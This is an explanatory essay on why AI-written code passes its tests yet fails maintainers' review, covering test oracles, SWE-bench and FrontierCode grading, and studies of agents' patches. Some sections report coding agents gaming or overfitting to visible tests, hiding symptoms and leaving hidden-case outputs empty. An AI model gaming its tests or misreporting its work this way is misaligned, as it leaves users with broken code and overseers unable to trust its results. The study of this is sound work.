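# Why AI-written code can pass its tests and still fail code review

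## What a test suite checks and what a reviewer checks

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. It usually produces a patch, which is a proposed set of edits to a program's source code. A patch goes through two checks before it reaches the program's users. The test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. In code review, someone other than the author reads the patch before it is merged into the program. Agents do much better on the tests than in review. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that people who run three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency.

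### From issue to merge

A change to an open-source project usually starts with an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. Suppose users of online shop software complain that the product list doesn't show how many pages it has. A developer or an AI agent writes a small function that calculates the number of pages, adds a couple of tests for it, and submits the change as a pull request (PR), a request that the project accept it.

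The new tests are unit tests, each of which runs one small piece of the program, often a single function, on a chosen input. The project will already have many other tests, which serve as regression tests. They passed before the patch and should still pass after it. If one fails, the patch has probably caused a regression, meaning it broke something that used to work.

Most large projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically runs the test suite on every pull request. It usually also runs a linter, which flags some common mistakes and breaches of the project's formatting rules. When everything passes, the pull request goes to a maintainer, a person responsible for the project, who decides whether to merge it (accept it into the main version).

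Google requires review for almost every change to its code. The author uploads a patch with a description, the reviewer comments on the changed lines, and the author uploads a new version. They repeat this, sometimes several times, until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Each patch needs approval that the code is understandable and does what the author claims, that it belongs in that part of the codebase, and that it follows the style of its programming language. One person often gives all three approvals. A patch is mergeable if its correctness, scope, tests and style are good enough for a maintainer to merge it. An escaped defect is a fault that gets through both tests and review and reaches users.

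### A formula that passes its tests

Here is the whole of the page-count function, in the notation of the programming language Python, where `n` is the number of items, `size` is the number per page, and `//` divides and throws away the remainder:

`n // size + 1`

The developer's two tests use 25 items and 7 items, at 10 per page. Both pass.

| Items | Formula gives | Pages needed | In the test suite |
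|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | yes |
| 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| 30 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 | no |

With 30 items the shop offers its customers a fourth page with nothing on it.

A reviewer can find this bug without running anything, by asking what the `+ 1` is for. It counts the last, partly filled page, but the formula adds it even when there is no such page, so the answer is one too high whenever the page size divides the number of items exactly. This reasoning takes a few seconds and covers 30, 40, 500 and every other such number at once. The usual fix is `(n + size - 1) // size`, which gives 3, 1 and 3 for the rows of the table.

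Two tests like the developer's would usually miss this fault. At 10 items per page, only one count in ten triggers it, so two tests with randomly chosen counts miss it 81% of the time. At 50 per page, twenty random tests still miss it about two times in three. A careful tester would try 30 straight away, because experienced programmers know that faults often occur at boundaries. But choosing that input takes much the same thought as reading the formula.

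### Why tests can only sample

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication that a circuit in his university's computer could perform. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each factor could take 2^27 values, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they didn't know in advance which ones they would ask for.

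Dijkstra concluded from this that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence", a remark programmers have quoted ever since. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he more harshly called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs. Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, someone can check it by trying each one. This is practical for a function of two yes-or-no values, which has four cases, but a shop's software has too many possible inputs to try them all.

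In a less quoted part of his argument, Dijkstra says that a tester who treats a mechanism as a closed box can only sample its behavior, and that going beyond sampling requires reasoning from its structure. He had mathematical proof in mind. A reviewer puzzling over a `+ 1` reasons much more loosely, but an argument about the formula still covers inputs that nobody ran. Dijkstra also noted why small doubts matter in large programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With a hundred components at 99% each, that is about 37%.

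A tester has to choose inputs and also know the right answer for each one. When there are no items, the faulty formula gives one page and the repaired formula gives none. The right answer depends on what the program is for. An online shop may well want one page, with a message that nothing matched the search, while a program that prints invoices should print nothing.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a "test oracle" as any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, and the "oracle problem" as the difficulty of getting one. Some oracles are easy to get. A crash is nearly always wrong, and an earlier version of the program can supply the right answers for whatever wasn't supposed to change. If a project has a full written specification, a tool can check results against it. Most projects don't have one, and the last resort is then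 a person who knows what the users expect and what is normal in the field.

Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if every program run it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct run. In general, no practical oracle is both. Their definitions cover single runs, but the same two kinds of error occur with whole patches. A false pass is a defective patch that the tests accept (a failure of soundness), and a false fail is a correct patch that they reject (a failure of completeness).

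The oracle problem is worse when the same author writes the code and the tests. A developer who mistakenly believes that 30 items need four pages will write code that returns 4 and a test that expects 4, so the test will pass.

### What a reviewer looks at

Finding bugs is the obvious reason for code review, and Google reports, with some surprise, that it isn't the main benefit the company gets from it. More important is that other engineers can understand the code and that it will still make sense as the codebase grows, since people read code many more times than they write it. Reviewers' checklists reflect this. Applied to the page-count patch, the things a reviewer considers and the two tests don't touch look roughly like this:

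- Intent. *What to look for in a code review*, a guide for reviewers, asks whether the change does what the developer meant and also whether what the developer meant is good for the users. Perhaps the people who filed the issue wanted a "next" button and had no interest in a number.
- Untested inputs, such as 30 items, no items, or a page size of zero, which makes the division crash.
- Effects on other code. Some other part of the shop may call the function and treat its result as the number of the last page, counting from zero. The suite catches that only if somebody once wrote a test for that part.
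- Scope. A patch that fixes the page count and also reorganises three unrelated files can pass every test, and the maintainer still has to read all of it.
- Duplication. The project may already have a function that divides and rounds up. A second copy works today, and then someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.
- Conventions for names, layout and where things go.
- Future maintenance. Owners of code at Google ask whether a change will be hard to maintain and whether their team has the expertise to do it.

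Reviewers also check the tests themselves. The checklist in MIT's *Code Review* includes whether tests exist, and notes that testable code isn't enough if nobody has tested it. A person reading the suite can notice that it lacks a case where the items exactly fill the last page, which a passing CI run can't reveal.

Some of a reviewer's checks can be automated. Linters now do much of the work of checking conventions, and Google says that automated tests and static analysis, which inspects code without running it, have reduced its reliance on people to check correctness. In principle, a project could turn several more of the items above into tests, but somebody would have to think of each one first.

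### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Published scores for coding agents come mostly from benchmarks. Paying maintainers to read every answer would be expensive for a benchmark with thousands of tasks, so an automated grader marks each patch as solved or failed, usually by running tests the agent has not seen. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the rest of the human author's patch and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human-written patch that the project merged for each issue is called the golden patch.

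Grading then goes as follows.

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the golden patch nor the tests that came with it.
2. The agent edits the code, and the grader applies the resulting patch to the codebase.
3. The grader runs the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch. They stand in for the question of whether the patch fixes the issue.
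4. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and should still pass. These are regression tests.
5. If every test in both groups passes, the task counts as solved. One failure and it counts as failed.

No step involves reading the code. If the page-count issue were a SWE-bench task and the tests with 25 and 7 items were its fail-to-pass tests, the faulty formula would score as a full solution. Of the real tasks, 60% have only one fail-to-pass test. Tasks also have a median of 51 further tests to catch regressions, but *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that the grader for the benchmark's later, filtered version runs only the tests in files that the golden patch's author touched. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project, fail an existing test, and still count as a solution.

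Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that running tests isn't enough to guarantee reliable code, because models' solutions were often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human ones. They also saw models solve exactly the problem they were given, with little regard for the style of the surrounding code.

The first big repair to the benchmark dealt with the opposite error, in which valid solutions fail the tests. One task came from an issue reporting that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so a sensible fix would fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such cases. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699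 randomly chosen tasks, with three people on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another major flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many of the longer ones as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

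Both severity ratings concern false fails. Annotators could use a free-text box to mention other problems, such as tests that an agent could easily game, but no rating measured how likely a wrong patch was to pass. In one of OpenAI's own examples of a good task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new test checks only that the function now handles this expression correctly. An annotator gave the test the best possible mark because every valid fix would pass it.

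OpenAI has since stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to remaining unfair tests and to models having seen the solutions in training. OpenAI also withdrew its advice to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. All three benchmarks use the same basic method of grading by hidden tests.

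People disagree about what to conclude from patches that pass such tests and fail review. Some think passing tests is weak evidence and people must read the code. Others think the gap is narrowing and comes largely from how people use agents, typically giving them a single attempt and no feedback. A third group thinks human review is itself too unreliable, and would rely instead on automatic checks, including AI reviewers (language models that look for faults in a patch or judge whether to merge it). The disagreement is about how many passing patches maintainers reject, whether those patches are wrong or only badly written, whether stronger tests or AI reviewers can find what people find, and how much time and money the checking takes.

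## The view that passing tests is weak evidence and people must read the code

People who hold this view start from the fact that tests check only a sample of what a program does. Passing them doesn't show that the program is the one somebody wanted, because other programs could give the same answers on the tested inputs.

The page-count function shows roughly how many other functions can pass the same tests. If we consider only item counts from 1 to 99, at 10 per page, and allow any whole number from 1 to 10 as an answer, a function is just a table with 99 entries, and there are 10^99 ways to fill it in. The developer's two tests, with 25 and 7 items, fix two entries. That leaves 10^97 tables that pass, including the faulty formula, and only one of them is correct. A third test would cut the number to 10^96.

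Programmers don't write programs by filling in tables at random. A competent programmer counting pages will write one of a handful of formulas, most of them right or nearly right, so two passing tests are decent evidence that code from that programmer is correct. The logic alone therefore doesn't settle how much evidence a pass provides, because that depends on how often the author writes correct code and how often wrong code passes the tests.

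### What share of passing patches is defective

Suppose that half of an agent's patches are correct, that every correct patch passes, and that 30% of the defective ones pass too. Out of 100 patches, 50 are correct and pass. Of the other 50, 15 pass. That makes 65 passing patches, of which 15, or 23%, are defective. In general, if c is the proportion of patches that are correct and f is the proportion of defective patches that pass, the defective share of passing patches is

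(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f)

| Case | Correct (c) | Defective patches that pass (f) | Defective share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 30% | 23% |
| Independent attempts until one passes | 50% | 30% | 23% |
| Editing until the visible tests pass | 50% | 80% | 44% |
| A better agent | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Developers often have an agent try again until a patch passes the tests. If the attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change the share of passing patches that are defective. Each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch, a 15% chance of producing a defective one that passes, and a 35% chance of failing, in which case the developer throws the patch away. Whichever attempt passes, the odds that it is correct are still 50 to 15. But retrying does increase the number of patches that pass, including defective ones. With one attempt each, 100 tasks yield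 65 passing patches, 15 of them defective, while with up to three attempts each they yield about 96, of which 22 are defective.

That assumes all tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, resampling increases the share of passing patches that are defective. Suppose the agent gets 90% of its patches right on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. After one attempt at each task, the share is still 23%, because most of the hard tasks have no passing patch yet. But if the agent keeps trying until every task has one, 73% of the passing patches for the hard tasks are defective, and the overall share rises to 38%.

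Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They used the exercises' original tests to pick solutions and a much larger set of tests to find the wrong ones among them. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely its passing solution was to be wrong. Assuming a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even if computing were free. The wrong solutions that passed the original tests also scored worse than the right ones on automatic measures of readability, such as naming and comments.

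The last row of the table counts against this view. Agents have improved fast, and if nine patches in ten are correct, only 3% of those that pass the same leaky tests are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also found that stronger models produced fewer false passes. One reply is that people give better agents harder work, which lowers c, the share of patches that are correct.

The inputs to this calculation are invented, but the 23% is close to a measured figure. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks that grades patches in the same way as SWE-bench. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a small model, 26.1% were wrong. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two language models both judged it incorrect and a script then showed that it broke something the original code and the golden patch both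 got right. That rule leaves out fixes that are merely incomplete, and another 37.3% of the patches were undetermined. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong by hand, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were, so the true figure for this kind of fault may be nearer 20%. Wrong patches appeared at every level of difficulty, even on tasks where all eight of the model's attempts passed.

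The calculation also assumes that no correct patch fails the tests. In the same audit, 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected at least one correct fix. If the tests in the first row rejected a fifth of the correct patches, the defective share would rise from 23% to 27%.

### When the agent can see the tests

SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the grade, but in ordinary work an agent can usually run the project's tests, read the failures and edit the code until the tests pass. Some of those edits fix only the symptom that a test detected and leave the fault in place. If half of all patches are still correct and pass, and 80% of the defective ones also pass, then 44% of the passing patches are defective.

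The correct proportion probably wouldn't stay at half, though, because failing tests also help an agent get things right. If editing raised it to 70%, the defective share would be 26%. At about 73%, the defective share would return to its original 23%. We therefore need evidence to say which effect is larger.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as a database's joins or grouping, but not the tests that combined features, though the specification said that people would combine them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Larger programs had larger gaps between the two scores. The 90th percentile of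 the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size, with a lot of scatter. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close them.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", but the gap alone doesn't establish that. Making features work together is harder than making each one work, so a buggy program written with no attempt to game the tests would also show a gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, warns that a raw gap between visible and hidden scores is not evidence of overfitting, where a solution fits the known cases but fails on others. It is fairer to compare the agents' gap with that of a good reference solution. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was larger than that of the best-known designs, but about half of the excess was related to the size of the buildings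 in the hidden set.

Reading what the agents built gives more direct evidence. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents that were asked to build or improve other agents fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs that optimised an existing agent and 13 of 33 that edited one. One of the resulting agents passed every validity check but left four of its five required output categories empty on every hidden case. Withholding the tests doesn't solve the problem either. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests could pass them even when the library the user had asked for was unused or didn't exist, while agents without access built too little of it.

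### The precedent in program repair

Researchers had encountered this problem before language models could write patches. In the early 2010s, GenProg was the best-known tool for repairing programs automatically. It made random edits to a faulty program, deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in it, and favoured the variants that passed more tests. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

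Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches produced the right outputs even on the tests. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The other 18 defects had at least one patch that passed, which Qi and colleagues called "plausible", but only two of the 18 had a correct patch.

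Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. When a lightly tested feature misbehaves, removing it can be enough to make the tests pass. Some of the deletions removed checks that had kept the program secure. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove or bypass code. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. When they reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches at all. The formula above predicts something like this when c is close to zero, because better tests then reject almost every patch.

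Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect the same year in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' course in C. Each program had two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to check the result. GenProg's patches passed all of the guiding tests but on average 68.7% of the checking tests. Patches from a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, averaged 72.1%. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it. More complete guiding suites gave better patches. The students also overfitted to their tests, and the tools did no worse than they did.

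These numbers can't be applied to today's agents, because GenProg had no representation of a program's purpose, while a language model is given the issue and has been trained on a huge amount of human code. But the history shows that a passing score can go unexamined for a long time. Several papers had analysed GenProg's patches, including one in which people were asked how easy the patches were to maintain, but Qi and colleagues found no earlier work that had systematically checked whether they were correct.

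### Training on test results

Training may be one reason language models in particular write code that passes its tests and is still wrong. In reinforcement learning, a coding model attempts many tasks, a test suite grades each attempt, and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. If a wrong patch passes, training reinforces it. Such a system would reward the wrong patches in the SWE-Gym audit. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent" and that training widens the gap between passing them and doing what people want.

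It is much less clear that rewarding models with weak tests makes them write worse code. In the cleanest experiment so far, Chuyifei Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 Python exercises. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and others for passing a set of about a hundred. The weak tests rewarded 2,821 solutions that the larger set rejected, and on inspection about 48% of these were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the two groups differed by 0.20 percentage points on new exercises. The untrained model had already been making the same mistakes, and training didn't make them more common, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing bad habits without creating new ones.

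The SWE-Gym study suggests the same thing. It trained a model with extra tests that caught a quarter of the false passes, but the model's scores on new tasks didn't detectably change.

In contrast, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes performance getting worse after problems with weak tests were added to the training set. Its authors "suspect" that the model learned to ignore corner cases, but this is a guess. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they can't rule out an effect in a large model after much longer training.

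A milder version of the worry is that tests don't reward code for being short, clear and easy to change, so training on them shouldn't improve those qualities. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies on improving such qualities and concluded that passing tests is weak evidence of whether code is readable, efficient or secure. Frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of one security benchmark. But Kadam also measured thirteen current models and found that more capable ones write more maintainable and secure code, though not more efficient code. Training on tests alone shouldn't produce those gains in maintainability and security.

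### Rules that nobody wrote down

An agent can also miss something it had no way of knowing. *The Verification Horizon* notes that a task's true purpose may lie in offline discussions, a project's customs or its maintainers' expectations, and that the text an agent receives may leave all of this out.

When a test in the SWE-Gym audit required something that the issue never mentioned, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue and let the same model try again. On average it passed 2.1 more times out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed level. On one task, a single added sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven. The original failures were false fails, so those patches weren't necessarily bad. But a maintainer's unwritten rule is much like a test's hidden requirement, and an agent's patch will often break the rule just because nobody stated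 it. The result suggests that stating such rules in the issue is a simple remedy.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, gives a real example. The engineer had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code. It crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it as a loop in a long, confidently worded pull request. The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output.

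Recursion that runs too deep can crash a Python program, but the engineer knew that this function never called itself more than a few times. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac treats as the same name by default. Vendetect's unit tests failed on Claude's version, but that version would have passed a thinner suite.

The same engineer had three leading models translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to an integer, into Python. All three produced the obvious translation, without a note that it behaves differently at the top of C's range. Python's integers can grow without limit, whereas C doesn't define the result of adding 1 to its largest integer. The right translation depends on what the C programmer was counting on, and the code doesn't show that.

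### Tests by the author of the code

Agents now often write the tests for their own patches, so the same mistaken belief can end up in both, as it did for the developer who thought that 30 items need four pages. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters for language models. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for small Python tasks, choosing faults that were fairly hard to detect. They then had models write tests for these programs, either from the task description alone or by continuing the conversation in which they had produced the faulty code.

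Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code caught about 14%. Konstantinou and colleagues think the tests' expected answers explain the difference. The number of tests doesn't explain it, and neither does coverage, since both kinds of suite ran over 95% of the lines on average. When a model could see the code, also showing it the task description made almost no difference, which suggests that it was describing what the code did and not what it should do. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help.

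The experiment shows that models write worse tests when they see faulty code. It varied what the model saw but not which model wrote the tests, so it doesn't show that a model in a fresh conversation will repeat its earlier mistaken assumptions, though that is a natural suspicion. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards.

If an agent's own tests catch 14% of faults, 86% of its defective patches pass. If half of all patches are correct, the formula then gives 46% of passing patches as defective. Writing the tests first lowers this only to 43%. Both figures are probably too high because the faults in the experiment were harder than average, but an agent's own tests still seem to add little evidence, whether it writes them before or after the code.

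### Honest defects and gaming

Most of the failures described so far are honest defects, in which the agent tried to solve the problem but made a mistake that no test covers. In gaming, the agent instead gets the tests to pass by exploiting them or their environment, without solving the problem. The Qwen Team reports that close monitoring cut the rate of gamed solutions on three versions of SWE-bench from 28.57% to 0.56%.

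Honest mistakes and test gaming can look identical, since both produce a green test report, but they call for different remedies. Adding tests gradually catches more honest mistakes, while an agent that games its tests may game the new ones as well. Much of the evidence above concerns honest mistakes. The largest group of false passes in Zhang's experiment contained 55 different wrong programs, none of which showed any sign of gaming. In *OWE-Bench*, the visible scores were the worst guide on seven tasks, and on five of those the main failure was that the agent hadn't tried its solution on cases like the hidden ones. The argument for reading the code doesn't depend on gaming, since the agent in the first row of the table never games its tests and 23% of its passing patches are still defective.

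### "Correct" code for the wrong problem

Maintainers who hold this view tend to complain more about code that misses its purpose than about code that fails on some inputs. Andrew Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine that has received a large number of AI-written pull requests. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports still seeing plenty of AI-written code that is "correct" but misses the point. It may solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody has, or hide a symptom without fixing the cause. A test suite can't show that a patch solves the wrong problem, because whoever writes a test has already decided what the problem is. Lamb also doesn't know of any valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

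In one of Lamb's cases, several contributors sent patches to the part of DataFusion that plans subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for some new query, and each introduced new bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a design that handles the general case. A test for each new query would have passed, so somebody had to look at the patches together to see that the approach was wrong.

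Lamb concedes in a footnote that all three problems are common in code written entirely by people. Lamb also thinks most of the new pull requests came from people who had typed a short prompt and barely looked at the result. So this is evidence about agents used carelessly, and a careful user might do much better. Still, it fits with the study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

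The arguments about tests show that a passing patch needs a further check that can look beyond the inputs somebody chose. They don't show that a person has to do that check, or would be good at it. Of the 65 passing patches mentioned earlier, 15 were defective. A reviewer who rejects ten of those 15 and none of the good patches reduces the defective share from 23% to 9%. If the reviewer catches only three, the share falls to 19%, which is barely worth the effort.

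Human review is wanted mostly because maintainers know things that aren't written down, including what the project is for, which customers or users depend on what, and which ideas the project has already tried. Lamb finds reviews by AI agents useful. But other maintainers have begun to approve pull requests seemingly because an agent approved them, and Lamb now checks approved patches before they are merged and asks for changes if they don't make sense in the system as a whole.

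## The view that the gap reflects how agents are asked, and is narrowing

If a maintainer rejects a patch for breaking an unwritten rule, some of the blame belongs to whoever didn't write it down. People who defend coding agents raise a similar objection to a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. The agents had one attempt at each task, received no reviewer comments, and often hadn't been told the project's conventions. A human contributor gets comments, addresses them and submits again.

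The defenders add that those agents are out of date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and several generations have followed it.

If the gap comes from the conditions agents work under, people could close much of it now by using agents better. If it comes from the models, and they are improving, it should shrink even for people who keep typing one-line prompts.

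### What comments and better instructions would change

Suppose a maintainer would merge half of an agent's test-passing patches as they stand, and each round of comments lets the agent fix 60% of those still unmerged. Out of 100 patches, the maintainer merges 50 at once, 30 after one round of comments and 12 after a second. The rejection rate falls from 50% to 8% with no change in the model.

By then, though, the maintainer has done 170 reviews (100, then 50, then 20), so this defence of agents still depends on someone who reads the code, finds the faults and can explain them. An agent can easily fix a misplaced file or a missing test after a comment, but comments would have done little for the DataFusion patches that added one special case after another, because the whole approach was wrong. If 20 of the 50 rejected patches are like that, more rounds of review can't raise the number accepted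 above 80.

Better instructions cost less than extra rounds of review, and the SWE-Gym audit suggests that they work.

A test by the security company 1Password had less encouraging results. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious security vulnerabilities. They varied whether the model had one attempt, could revise its patch with the help of a validator, or could explore freely. They also varied the prompts' style and how complete and correct their information was. A patch succeeded if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Across all conditions combined, both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

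The sample was small and difficult, with only six complex vulnerabilities, and a validator is a poor substitute for a maintainer who can explain what is wrong. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a second try with some automatic feedback will usually be enough. The researchers' recommendations are also about how to use agents, but they are expensive to follow. They call for tightly constrained environments and oversight by skilled engineers who know the codebase.

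### From band-aids to the right ballpark

The open-source developer Miguel de Icaza (2026) describes the improvement in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. He maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal emulators, the windows in which people type commands. He estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI.

The early AI patches mostly sat in forks, other people's copies of the project. In one fork, somebody had run an agent on every open issue at once, and none of the resulting patches were worth merging. They covered up symptoms of deeper faults. Over the past year, de Icaza writes, AI fixes have gone from flatly wrong or lazy to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Users who would once have sent a bug report now send a detailed patch.

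A roughly correct patch still isn't ready to merge. De Icaza finds that many agents take the shortest path to a passing test without looking at the rest of the library, and that their first version often needs work. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza runs two AI reviewers on it, then either sends the contributor the findings or finishes the patch personally. METR's agents had no chance to make such revisions, and the process seems to work for SwiftTerm. But review and revision can also go badly. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, which can "fill a maintainer with rage".

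This is one person's recollection of one library, and the contributors may have changed along with the models. The early patches were mostly experiments that nobody submitted, while the later ones came from users who had run into a bug and cared enough to send a fix. Lamb's account of DataFusion, from about the same time, is more pessimistic. To tell how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the contributors, someone would have to give different models the same tasks and judge the results by a maintainer's standards.

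### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark for this purpose. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own codebase.

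In FrontierCode, the agent gets the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style, along with a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Giving the agent these guidelines removes one of the unequal conditions. Another remains, because no reviewer comments on the code and the agent never revises it.

Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. FrontierCode also has some less common checks.

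In one check, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. Suppose the issue is that the shop shows an empty fourth page for 30 items. If the agent repairs the formula and adds a test with 25 items, the old code passes that test too, so the test would never have caught the bug and the agent fails the check. A test that expects three pages for 30 items fails on the old code. The check doesn't establish that the expected answer is right, though, because a test that wrongly expects five pages for 30 items would also fail on the old code. The check is also easy to pass when the task is to add a new function, since any test that calls the function fails if it doesn't exist yet.

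The scope check tests whether the patch changes only what it needs to. The maintainer can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and can cap the number of files, changed lines or net added lines. Where these rules are too crude, a language model judges whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function.

Language models also judge qualities such as readability against written instructions, and on complex tasks they adapt the hidden tests to the patch. For example, if the reference solution names a function `page_count` and the agent names it `count_pages`, a model can change the name in the test so that a good patch doesn't fail. This should reduce false fails, but it risks letting a faulty patch through if the model also changes an expected answer.

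To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then tried to fail with a valid but unusual one. The author also had to write four solutions of different quality and check that their scores fell in a sensible order. A researcher at Cognition reviewed every task.

### Blockers, and a warning split in two

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover problems that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, including wrong behaviour and, for some tasks, poor performance or changes outside the agreed scope. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability that wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

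If the blockers in a task carry 70% of the weight and two style criteria carry 20% and 10%, a patch that passes every blocker but fails the larger style criterion scores 80%. A patch that fails one blocker scores zero, even if it is otherwise perfect. Cognition runs each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reports the average for the best level. A score of 13% therefore means that most of the patches failed a blocker, and the few that didn't may have been excellent.

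Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that most of its lost points came from failing blockers. On the full set of 150 tasks, the model cleared all the blockers in 57.6% of its runs and scored 53.8% (Cognition, 2026). Dividing the score by the share of runs that cleared the blockers shows that those runs earned about 93% of the available weight on average, so style points made little difference, at least for this model.

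Some blockers are themselves matters of design, however. In one task, based on a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that the program prints. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the output channel that programs normally use for such messages. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wants all of the text to go through the new function:

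`LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n" << "second line\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest to standard error directly:

`LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";`
`std::cerr << "second line\n";`

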